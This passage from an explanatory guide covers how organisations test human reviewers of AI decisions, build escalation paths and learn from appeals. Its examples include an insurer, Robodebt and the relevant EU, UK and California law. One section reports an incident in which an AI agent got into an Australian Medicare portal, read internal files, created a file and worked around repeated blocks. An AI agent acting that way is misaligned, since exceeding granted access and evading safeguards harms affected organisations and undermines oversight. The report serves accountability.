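A handler could catch every seeded error by rejecting every recommendation, so the insurer also has to measure how often she rejects correct ones. Signal detection theory, a standard method for scoring how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

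Here, a hit is a wrong output that the reviewer rejects, so the hit rate is the catch rate. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. A high hit rate can reflect a tendency to reject most outputs, whether right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy*, in which language models act as the overseers, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99 per cent of wrong recommendations but also 58 per cent of correct ones.

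The theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong outputs from her general readiness to reject. It measures the ability with an index called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and higher values mean she distinguishes them better. The insurer's handlers have a hit rate of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent (280 out of 53,200), which gives a *d′* of about 2.0.

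This helps the insurer choose a remedy. Suppose managers tell handlers to override whenever they have a doubt, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent. If the handlers' ability stays the same, the standard model predicts that they will catch 65 per cent of errors, more than twice as many as before. But they will also wrongly override 2,660 correct recommendations, and 6.5 per cent of final decisions will be wrong, a higher share than with no review.

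If better evidence raised *d′* to 3 and the false-alarm rate didn't change, handlers would catch about 67 per cent of errors and only 2.1 per cent of final decisions would be wrong. Either change would greatly improve the catch rate, but only better evidence would reduce the share of final decisions that are wrong.

More suspicion can still help if handlers refer doubtful claims to a colleague instead of changing the outcome themselves. A false alarm then takes 12 minutes, and the outcome stays correct if the colleague gets it right. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, handlers would refer about 4,500 claims a quarter, taking about 900 hours. Gan and Gan suggest this as a temporary measure when an automated checker fails. In their model, a team that catches 50 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate catches 79 per cent when it accepts a 20 per cent rate.

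Measuring *d′* requires enough correct cases as well as enough errors. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 of each gives a standard error of about 0.25 for *d′*, and adding 300 correct cases reduces it to 0.16. The insurer's false alarms are so rare that a test with 100 correct claims would probably produce none, so it should estimate the false-alarm rate by re-deciding the overridden claims, as in the table.

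### What other records can explain

A catch rate of 30 per cent doesn't tell the insurer why handlers miss the rest. Three kinds of record can help.

Review times show where handlers rush, but an average can hide this. An average of 8.6 minutes could mean that every claim gets about that long, or that half get about 15 minutes and the rest about two. The insurer should look at how the times are distributed for each type of claim. Very short times are strong evidence that nobody read the documents. A file can stay open while the handler is away from the desk, so a long time is only weak evidence that somebody read them.

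The log may also show which documents a handler opened. Suppose handlers opened the relevant document in 40 of the 100 seeded claims and caught 27 of those errors, but caught only three in the other 60. Handlers who opened the document usually found the error, so the insurer should make sure handlers have the time to open it and are in the habit of doing so. But it shouldn't attribute the whole difference to opening the document, since handlers who were already suspicious would have been more likely to open it.

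The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught more of the planted errors when it could look up more figures. It caught none with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and 100 per cent with nine. The test used 25 faulty drafts at each level and is not direct evidence about people, but the insurer could run a similar trial by giving handlers different amounts of time.

The third record is the handler's own judgement before she sees the AI's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such judgements to measure separately how people respond to good and bad advice when their first answer differed from the AI's. For example, a handler might initially disagree with the AI on 100 claims, 60 of which the AI gets right. If she switches to the AI's answer on 45 of those 60 and on 30 of the 40 it gets wrong, she has followed good and bad advice at the same rate, 75 per cent,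 so her switches show no ability to tell good advice from bad.

First judgements also show whether handlers can still assess claims without AI. Gan and Gan cite a study of doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, theShare in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain some of the fall. Still, an insurer that plans to rely on its handlers during a system failure should test them without the AI. US nuclear regulators already require something similar of reactor operators, who take an operating test every year and practise responding to abnormal events.

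### When to repeat the tests

A catch rate is specific to the AI system as well as to the people who review its output. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) examined how well people catch an algorithm's false matches. Stricter settings reduced the number of false matches, but people caught a smaller share of those that remained. The share they caught also varied between algorithms with similar accuracy.

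An improved model could therefore make fewer errors, but ones that reviewers find harder to catch. If an update cut the error rate from 5 to 3 per cent and the catch rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the share of claims with an uncaught error would fall only from 3.5 to 2.7 per cent. The insurer should repeat the seeded test after every significant update. It should also repeat the test after a large change in the review team, because the old result described different people. Insurance Thought Leadership lists other reasons to increase scrutiny, including new products, changes in the data, more complaints and a sudden rise in overrides.

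### Objections to testing reviewers

Staff may feel watched, and to some extent they are. The insurer can make this more acceptable by telling handlers that it uses seeded tests, as the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues did, without revealing which claims are tests. It can show each handler the errors she missed soon afterwards and give managers only team-level results. It should also tell handlers what the results are for. If it promises to use them to fix workloads and then uses them to dismiss someone, it will lose the staff's cooperation, and four or five tests per person are too few to justify a dismissal.

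Managers may try to improve a poor result by setting a target for overrides. Handlers could meet it by changing a payment from $1,000 to $990, without making decisions more accurate. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, shows how targets can distort review. According to the EDPS, performance targets put the number of debt notices staff issued ahead of their accuracy, and many staff processed the notices without proper review. The insurer should monitor the override rate but set no target for it. If it wants a target, it should use the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together, since a handler can't improve both by overriding at random.

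Handlers may also learn to recognise seeded cases. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. In the study by Buser and colleagues, average scores rose over four years, perhaps partly because screeners had seen the same images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. The US Transportation Security Administration's archived page *Covert Testing* describes a similar practice for tests with real objects, in which testers devise harder tests when officers begin to find the objects consistently.

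The insurer can also check whether its seeded errors are too easy. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on seeded ones. The insurer's handlers miss 70 per cent of both, so the ratio is 1. If they had missed only 40 per cent of the seeded errors, the ratio would be 1.75, showing that the seeded test overstated how well the handlers catch the AI's errors.

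For some decisions, nobody knows the correct answer. Two good managers may disagree about whom to promote, and Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy at once. An organisation can still test reviewers on the parts of these decisions that have a correct answer. For example, it can plant a wrong employment date in an AI summary, or leave out half of a candidate's experience, and see whether the manager notices.

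For the rest, it can ask several people to decide the same cases independently. If they agree with each other 80 per cent of the time, an AI that agrees with each of them 80 per cent of the time isn't demonstrably worse than a colleague. It can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the candidate's name, and see whether the final decision changes. These tests measure consistency, and managers can be consistently wrong. Later results, including successful appeals, can reveal some of those mistakes, but a company rarely learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

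## Making escalation reach someone who can act

In the fourth quarter, the insurer's handlers correctly overrode 840 of the AI's recommendations. Each override corrected one claim but left the cause of the error in the system. To fix the cause, the insurer needs a working escalation path.

### The five parts of an escalation path

A working escalation path has a trigger, a named recipient with the power to stop the system, a deadline, an answer to whoever raised the concern, and a record.

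| Part | What it settles | The insurer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What is enough to raise a concern | A handler sees the same kind of AI error twice in a week |
| Recipient | Who decides, and who decides when that person is away | The director of claims operations, who can switch off the recommendations, or her named deputy |
| Deadline | When the decision is due, and what happens if nobody makes it | Two working days, after which the recommendations go off for that type of claim |
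| Answer | What the person who raised the concern hears | The decision and the reasons for it, within a week |
| Record | What anyone can check afterwards | The concern, the time of each step, the decision and the claims affected |

Many organisations name a committee or a shared mailbox as the recipient of concerns. A committee that meets monthly can't stop a system between meetings, and no particular person has to check a shared mailbox. The recipient also needs ways to act that stop short of switching everything off. If the director could only remove the recommendations from all 56,000 claims at once, she would reasonably hesitate to do so over a fault that affects burst-pipe claims.

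Busy people miss deadlines, so the process needs a default for when the deadline passes. In the insurer's example, the recommendations switch off if the director hasn't acted by then. That could slow the handlers down, so the company might use this default only for large claims and send unanswered concerns about small ones to the director's manager.

Each hand-off is another chance to lose a concern. If concerns have to pass through four people, and each person forwards 90 per cent of what they receive, about 66 per cent arrive. If staff also send each concern by a second route, such as a direct line to internal audit, and that route is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, about 88 per cent arrive by at least one route.

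Research offers little help in choosing between designs. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no measures of human oversight or redress in the governance literature. They also observed that organisations routinely deploy these models without naming an accountable party or defining a route to correction. The five parts are therefore a practical specification, and nobody has shown by experiment how much each contributes.

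### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger can raise a concern before anyone notices a problem. It alerts a named person when a figure crosses a set limit. The insurer already collects suitable figures, including the override rate, the share of claims that AI pays by itself and the number of successful appeals.

A tight limit catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. The insurer's handlers review about 4,300 claims a week and override about 86 of them. Even if neither the AI nor the handlers changed, the weekly number of overrides would fall outside the range of 68 to 104 (two standard deviations either side of 86) by chance about once every five months. That is tolerable for one figure, but similar limits on 50 figures would produce more than two false alarms a week, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

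Widening the limits to three standard deviations, or roughly 59 to 114 overrides, would cut false alarms across all 50 figures to about seven a year, but smaller faults would take longer to show up. The true number of false alarms would be higher than this estimate, because the calculation treats claims as independent and a single storm can produce hundreds of similar ones.

The trigger should respond to falls in overrides as well as rises. A drop to 40 a week is as ambiguous as any low override rate, so somebody should find out the cause.

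For the most serious faults, the software should stop automatically and resume only when a person approves. For example, if automatic payments in one day reached three times their usual total, the system could hold further payments until the director released them.

### Concerns from staff

Automatic triggers catch only the problems someone thought to measure. A claims handler may notice that the AI treats every burst pipe as gradual wear long before the error shows up in weekly figures. She is more likely to report it if it takes only a minute. A button in the claim file could attach the claim, the AI's output and the model version, so she only has to write what is wrong.

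An employee with a concern usually takes it to her line manager, who may have a speed target that depends on the AI. This is one reason to have a second route. Another is that managers can mistake a concern about the work for a personnel problem. The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* reports an example that did not involve AI. A whistleblower alleged that staff at the accounting firm had misused confidential information to bid for audit contracts. A government-commissioned review found that the firm treated this primarily as an "employment matter" and paid too little attention to whether the allegations might be true. It also found that the firm's response "lacked clear ownership" at critical points.

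The insurer can avoid this by separating the two questions. Someone who understands the claims system checks whether the handler is right about the AI, and the personnel department deals with anything that concerns her job.

Escalation matters even more where staff can't correct individual cases themselves, because they can then help the person affected only by getting someone else to act. In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, criticised an algorithm that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimated people's needs, and assessors were not allowed to adjust its wrong results, according to the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

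### Concerns from the people affected

When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows things about the damage that nobody at the company does, but she sees only her own case and may not know that AI was involved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian public inquiry, recommended that departments using automated decisions explain in plain language how the process works and give people a clear path to a review. It also recommended making the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, who can look for faults that no single claimant could find.

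Organisations need to learn from successful challenges to their decisions, whatever legal right people have to contest them. An insurance appeals officer who treats each appeal as a dispute about one claim will reopen that claim and then close the file. The insurer should have the officer record whether the AI's recommendation was wrong, and why. Three successful appeals with the same cause could then automatically trigger escalation.

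Advice charities and other advocates can spot patterns sooner because they see many cases. The Royal Commission suggested that the government consider a national telephone line for them. It also recommended that staff hold off recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law explicitly authorises them to proceed. This limits the harm from a wrong decision while somebody looks into it.

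### Robodebt: five years of warnings

Robodebt, the scheme that recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, continued for years after government lawyers first warned against it. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy. The scheme estimated what benefits people had been due by "income averaging", which spread their income evenly over a period. This is simple arithmetic and hardly counts as AI, but the officials who doubted it had the same difficulty as a handler who doubts a model.

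A June 2014 DHS minute described the main features of the robodebt scheme without identifying the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. That year, a DHS assistant director had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. According to Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023), a director shared these reservations but felt there was too little time to hold the proposal back. In November, lawyers advised DSS that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached DHS.

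The government introduced the scheme in 2015. DHS consulted lawyers three times that year but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful, SBS reports. At least one DHS manager knew of the 2014 advice, according to a later investigation by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. It found that he had intentionally misled DSS officials preparing a submission to Cabinet (Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*).

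The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In 2017 a senior DHS lawyer raised concerns (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, 2023). Meanwhile, DSS obtained new legal advice that accepted averaging as a last resort. The new advice contradicted the 2014 advice and cited no legislation or case law, but it helped persuade the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the scheme was lawful (Lawyers Weekly, *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation into the scheme. The Commission did not refer her or the DHS manager for prosecution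 because there was too little admissible evidence.

More adverse legal advice followed in August 2018 and March 2019. The lawyer who became chief counsel of DSS in 2019 knew about both, and about the 2014 advice, but told the Royal Commission that he had not passed them on because he believed they were "no longer of significance" (JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023)). Another official said he had thought advice given for one recipient's court case applied only to her. His questioner pointed out that the advice concerned legislation that also applied to other recipients (InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022)).

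In November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Robodebt had more than 500,000 victims, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

The two departments had plenty of triggers for escalation, but each warning went to somebody who could file it, reinterpret it or leave it for a colleague, and nobody had to decide by a certain date whether the scheme should continue. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would fill these gaps. It recommended that a department that receives draft legal advice should, within three months, either have it finalised or record why not. It also recommended that the two agencies disclose legal advice to each other wherever their work overlaps, and that appeal decisions raising significant legal questions go to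 senior officials, so that a ruling on one person's debt can change how the department treats other people's debts.

Deadlines would not have stopped the officials who misled their colleagues. The anti-corruption commission cleared the minister who had taken the scheme forward, finding that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice (Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"*). If a decision-maker sees only a summary, whoever writes it controls which concerns reach them. The Royal Commission therefore recommended attaching the legal advice itself to budget proposals that go to ministers. The insurer could similarly send the director the handler's own words and the claim file along with any manager's summary.

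### An AI agent on an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent working on an internal task about medical spending for OpenAI got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

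The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct who found out when. All times are Australian.

| Date | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 am | Nobody, as far as the published record shows |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs | OpenAI |
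| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody new |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | Its cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and rates the incident "low" in impact; the portal goes offline at 6 pm | More of the agency's executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, a national intelligence agency |
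| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's office passes the news on | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials |

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, counted 84 days between the breach and the email. He dated the breach to 18 June, the date in San Francisco, but it was already 19 June in Australia. Counting from 19 June, it took 88 days for the portal to go offline. For the first 54 days, there is no sign that anyone had noticed the breach. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the agency, and the agency took another five days to take the portal offline.

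The longest delay therefore came before anyone had a concern to escalate, so a deadline that starts when somebody reports a problem would not have shortened it. The agent had met repeated blocks and found ways round them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Repeated blocked attempts seem a natural trigger for automatic escalation, although whether this would have worked depends on how OpenAI monitored its agents at the time.

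OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). Services Australia also investigated before it acted. Its staff read the email on a Friday, started checking the weakness on Monday and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening. Both organisations could have taken a simple, reversible step first. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August, and the agency could have closed a statistics page for a few days while it checked.

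OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox where no particular person was expecting it. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. An organisation whose AI can affect outsiders should find out in advance whom to call at the bodies it is most likely to affect, and should phone as well as write.

The "low" rating made sense as a description of the harm, since nobody had found evidence of stolen records, but it was a poor guide to who needed to know. The incident was the first of its kind in Australia and led to a government taskforce, yet nobody had told the AI Safety Institute when a member of the minister's staff asked about it on 19 September. An organisation should rate an AI fault on both the damage it has done so far and how far it could spread. If the insurer's AI underpays one claimant by $50, the harm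 is small, but the rule behind the underpayment may apply to 40,000 claims.

### The internal channel that California requires

SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an internal route for raising safety concerns. This requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

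Section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update her every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

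That exception deals with one weakness of an ordinary reporting line, where the person under suspicion may control what others hear. Monthly updates also let the employee see when nothing is happening, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that she can then take the concern elsewhere. A company could update an anonymous employee by giving her a case number and posting replies that she can look up with it.

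The channel is incomplete as an escalation path. The law doesn't require the company to name a recipient who can stop a model, and it sets no deadline for a decision. A company could tell an employee every month for a year that its investigation continues and still comply with that part of the law. Directors might also wait almost three months to hear about an urgent report.

The channel is also narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Medicare incident did far less damage, so an employee would probably have had to argue that it pointed to a larger danger or that the company had broken the transparency rules. The section refers to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical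 safety incidents. LawAI considers it unclear exactly who belongs to that group, but notes that it excludes contractors, even though AI companies often use them for safety testing.

An employee needs only good faith to submit a report through the channel, but to be protected from retaliation under the same section, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. An employee who sincerely reports a weak suspicion may therefore have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes her. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is little money for a company of this size, although the employee can also sue.

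SB 53 doesn't cover the insurer, but the insurer could adopt the law's regular updates, quarterly report to directors and rule about accused executives. It should open the channel to everyone who works on claims, including contractors, and set no minimum level of harm for raising a concern.

### Measuring what happens to concerns

The insurer can judge its escalation path by five measures: how many concerns people raised and who raised them, how long a decision took, how many concerns changed a case, how many changed the system, and how many were repeats, meaning concerns about a fault somebody had already reported. The fourth-quarter results that follow are invented.

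| Source | Raised | Median days to a decision | Changed a case | Changed the system | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Staff | 30 | 20 | 24 | 1 | 18 |
| Claimants, through appeals | 500 | 18 | 300 | 0 | 180 |

Appeals corrected 300 claims but led to no change in the system, even though 180 of those claims involved a fault that an earlier appeal had already revealed. The appeals team probably has no way to raise concerns with the director of claims operations. If a company reported only the 300 corrections, its appeals process would look like a success.

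The 18 repeats among the staff concerns point to the same problem. The 30 concerns describe only 12 separate faults. Sixteen were about the AI undervaluing water damage, which handlers were still reporting because nobody had fixed it. The insurer should count faults as well as concerns, because one change to the system could resolve all 16 reports.

The insurer would understate its time to a decision if it counted only decided concerns. At the end of the quarter, 12 of the 30 staff concerns were still undecided. The 18 decided ones took a median of six days, but the median for all 30 is 20 days. The open concerns include the slowest ones, which are often the hardest or the least welcome. The insurer should also report the age of its oldest open concern. At DSS in late 2019, that figure would have been five years.

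None of these figures should become a target. Some concerns are mistaken, so a director who rejects one after looking into it has done her job. A manager under pressure to reduce the number of concerns can do so most easily by discouraging people from raising them.

### Why silence proves little, and how a drill helps

When a department's quarterly figures show no concerns, it may have no problems. It's also possible that staff don't notice the AI's mistakes, don't know where to report them, or expect trouble if they do, or that their reports are getting lost on the way.

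Macdonald reports that some public servants anonymously told the Robodebt inquiry they had felt silenced when they voiced concerns, and that some eventually left the public service. Their departure would have left fewer people in the department to object to a scheme that was still unlawful. KPMG Australia had identified barriers to reporting misconduct by 2020, but the later review found little evidence that the firm had adequately addressed them.

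The insurer's records show that its handlers correctly overrode the AI 840 times in the quarter but raised only 30 concerns, so the insurer can rule out that they report few errors because they notice few. If three of its roughly 23 handlers raised 25 of those concerns, the company should ask the others what happens when they find a mistake.

The insurer can test the rest of the path with a drill, in which it plants a concern and tracks where it goes. Unlike a seeded test, a drill starts after somebody has noticed an error, and it shows whether the concern reaches someone who can act on it.

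The organiser begins with a realistic fault, such as a copy of a closed claim in which the AI has misread the policy's start date. A handler who has agreed to help reports it by the normal route. Only the handler, the organiser and one senior manager know that the concern is planted. The organiser then records when somebody opens the report, when it reaches the director, what the director decides and when the handler gets an answer.

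The drill should continue until someone switches off the AI's recommendations. Otherwise the insurer may learn during a real fault that a software update removed the director's permission to do so. If stopping all the recommendations would disrupt too many claims, she can stop them for one small type of claim for an hour. This also shows whether the handlers can carry on without the AI.

Drills should test different weaknesses. One can start with a simulated breach of an automatic limit, another with an appeal from a fictional claimant. One should arrive on a Friday afternoon while the director is on holiday. Sending a test message to the Services Australia inbox would have taken little effort and shown that an urgent email could go unread for more than a day.

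A failed drill is strong evidence because it shows where the concern stopped, but a successful one proves less. A path that loses one concern in five will still pass four drills in a row 41 per cent of the time. The insurer would need 14 consecutive successes to bring that chance below 5 per cent. People may also take more care if they suspect a drill, so the organiser should compare response times in drills with those for real concerns.

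Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. They should treat every concern as real until the organiser says otherwise, because the worst result would be someone dismissing a genuine warning as an exercise. A drill also can't show whether an employee would dare to report her own manager, because the handler who helps with the drill is acting with permission and has nothing to fear.

### What appeals reveal about refusals

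Appeals give an organisation outside evidence about its decisions, because the people who bring them don't depend on it for their jobs. The largest recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans in the US Medicare programme. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval before they receive certain kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the data that insurers must send to the federal government.

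In 2024 the insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, or about 9 per cent of all refusals. The data don't show which refusals involved AI, so they can't be used to judge AI review.

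A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, because the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, as KFF notes. A patient who doesn't appeal may have been wrongly refused. KFF's analysis of 2022 data, as reported by Healthcare Dive, suggested that people may not know about the appeals process or may find it intimidating.

The reversal rate is also weak evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed. Plans from Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate among the large insurers (1.6 per cent) and the lowest reversal rate (51 per cent). If people appealed only their strongest cases, insurers with few appeals would tend to have high reversal rates instead. Insurers differ in their members, rules and paperwork, so an outsider can't work out the number of wrong refusals from these two figures.

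An organisation can find that number for itself by checking a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *o* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one was rightly refused, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

*ao* + (1 − *a*)*u*

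The insurer refused 10,000 claims in the fourth quarter. Claimants appealed 500 of the refusals and won 300 of those appeals. The successful appeals alone suggest that 3 per cent of refusals were wrong. Applying the 60 per cent success rate to every refusal would give 6,000 wrong refusals, but people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal.

To find *u*, the insurer runs a blind re-review of a random 400 of the 9,500 refusals that nobody appealed. Forty of them, or 10 per cent, were wrong, which implies about 950 wrong refusals among the 9,500. Adding the 300 successful appeals gives 1,250, so about 12.5 per cent of all refusals were wrong, about four times the rate estimated from appeals alone.

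The 95 per cent interval for the unappealed refusals is about 7 to 13 per cent, which puts the overall figure between about 10 and 16 per cent. If 60 of the 300 successful appeals were decided on documents the handler never had, the original refusals in those cases were reasonable, and the best estimate would fall to 11.9 per cent. The overall figure is well above 3 per cent in both cases.

The result also shows that the insurer's mistakes are concentrated in refusals. Its earlier blind re-review suggested that 2,240 of the 56,000 claims that handlers decide end with a wrong outcome. Refusals are 18 per cent of those claims, but on these estimates they account for more than half of the wrong outcomes. The company could not have learned this from its override log or from the number of appeals.

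At 12 minutes a claim, the sample took 80 hours, and deciding all 9,500 unappealed refusals again would take 1,900 hours. The insurer should pay the 40 claimants it has found and then look for what their cases have in common. If 25 of the 40 involved water damage, it could re-examine every refused water claim first and reach many of the other 910 or so people without checking every file. It should also send the finding to the director of claims operations as a concern with its own deadline, because the AI will keep recommending the same refusals until somebody changes it.

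## What law and supervisors require

The insurer has practical reasons, and in some places legal ones, to test its handlers and record what they decide. The rules that apply depend on where its customers live and what it insures. The table covers the main rules as of late 2026.

| Regime | Who is bound | What the human must be able to do | What to record | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and the organisations that use them ("deployers") | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
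| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people solely by automated means | Step in when the person affected asks | Evidence of compliance, usually including an impact assessment | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, under UK law | Change the outcome before it takes effect, or else step in on request | Evidence of compliance, usually including an impact assessment | 5 February 2026 |
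| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Larger businesses that let software make significant decisions about Californians without human involvement | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | A risk assessment, kept for at least five years | 1 January 2027; 31 December 2027 for assessments of existing uses |
| US guidance on model risk | Nobody strictly; the guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Challenge a model, with the expertise, independence and influence to change it | An inventory of models, and documentation | 17 April 2026 |
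| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | All financial institutions | Oversee AI to a degree that matches the risk | An inventory of AI uses, including who is accountable | 7 October 2027 for governance and the inventory; 7 October 2028 for controls such as human oversight |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply mainly to systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). In insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The insurer's system for household claims therefore probably falls outside these duties, however many claims it pays by itself. A provider can also decide that a listed system only does preparatory work and so isn't high-risk, unless the system profiles people. The provider makes that judgement itself, like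 an employer under New York's Local Law 144.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

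Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. A reviewer can understand automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation, so a training certificate would be weak evidence that oversight is effective.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act explicitly requires logs to identify the reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It doesn't specify that logs must show whether the reviewer opened the file. An organisation that keeps only the minimum might be unable to calculate how often its reviewers override the system. If it deletes logs after six months, they will also be gone by the time a rejected applicant complains eight months after the decision.

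These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under EU safety law.

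Article 111 gives systems on the market before the deadline a grace period, which ends if their design changes significantly. A company that relies on it needs to record every model update and be able to explain why none was significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends in August 2030 even without such a change, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

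### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and isn't limited to a list of uses. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

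In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much riskier for organisations to assume, as many had, that Article 22 didn't apply to them because an employee took the final step. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, and argued that it just supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

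The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

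The ruling matters to anyone who buys or sells scores. Suppose the insurer has customers in the EU, and its handlers refuse nine in ten claims that a vendor's fraud tool scores above 90. The vendor may then be making automated decisions about people who have never heard of it.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high refusal rate could simply mean that the scores are good. Blind re-review can help show whether the score is influencing decisions. If experienced handlers who don't see the score refuse only 60 of the same 100 claims, the score is probably changing the outcome for about 30 claimants. That result wouldn't settle the legal question, but it would be much better evidence than a statement that handlers make up their own minds.

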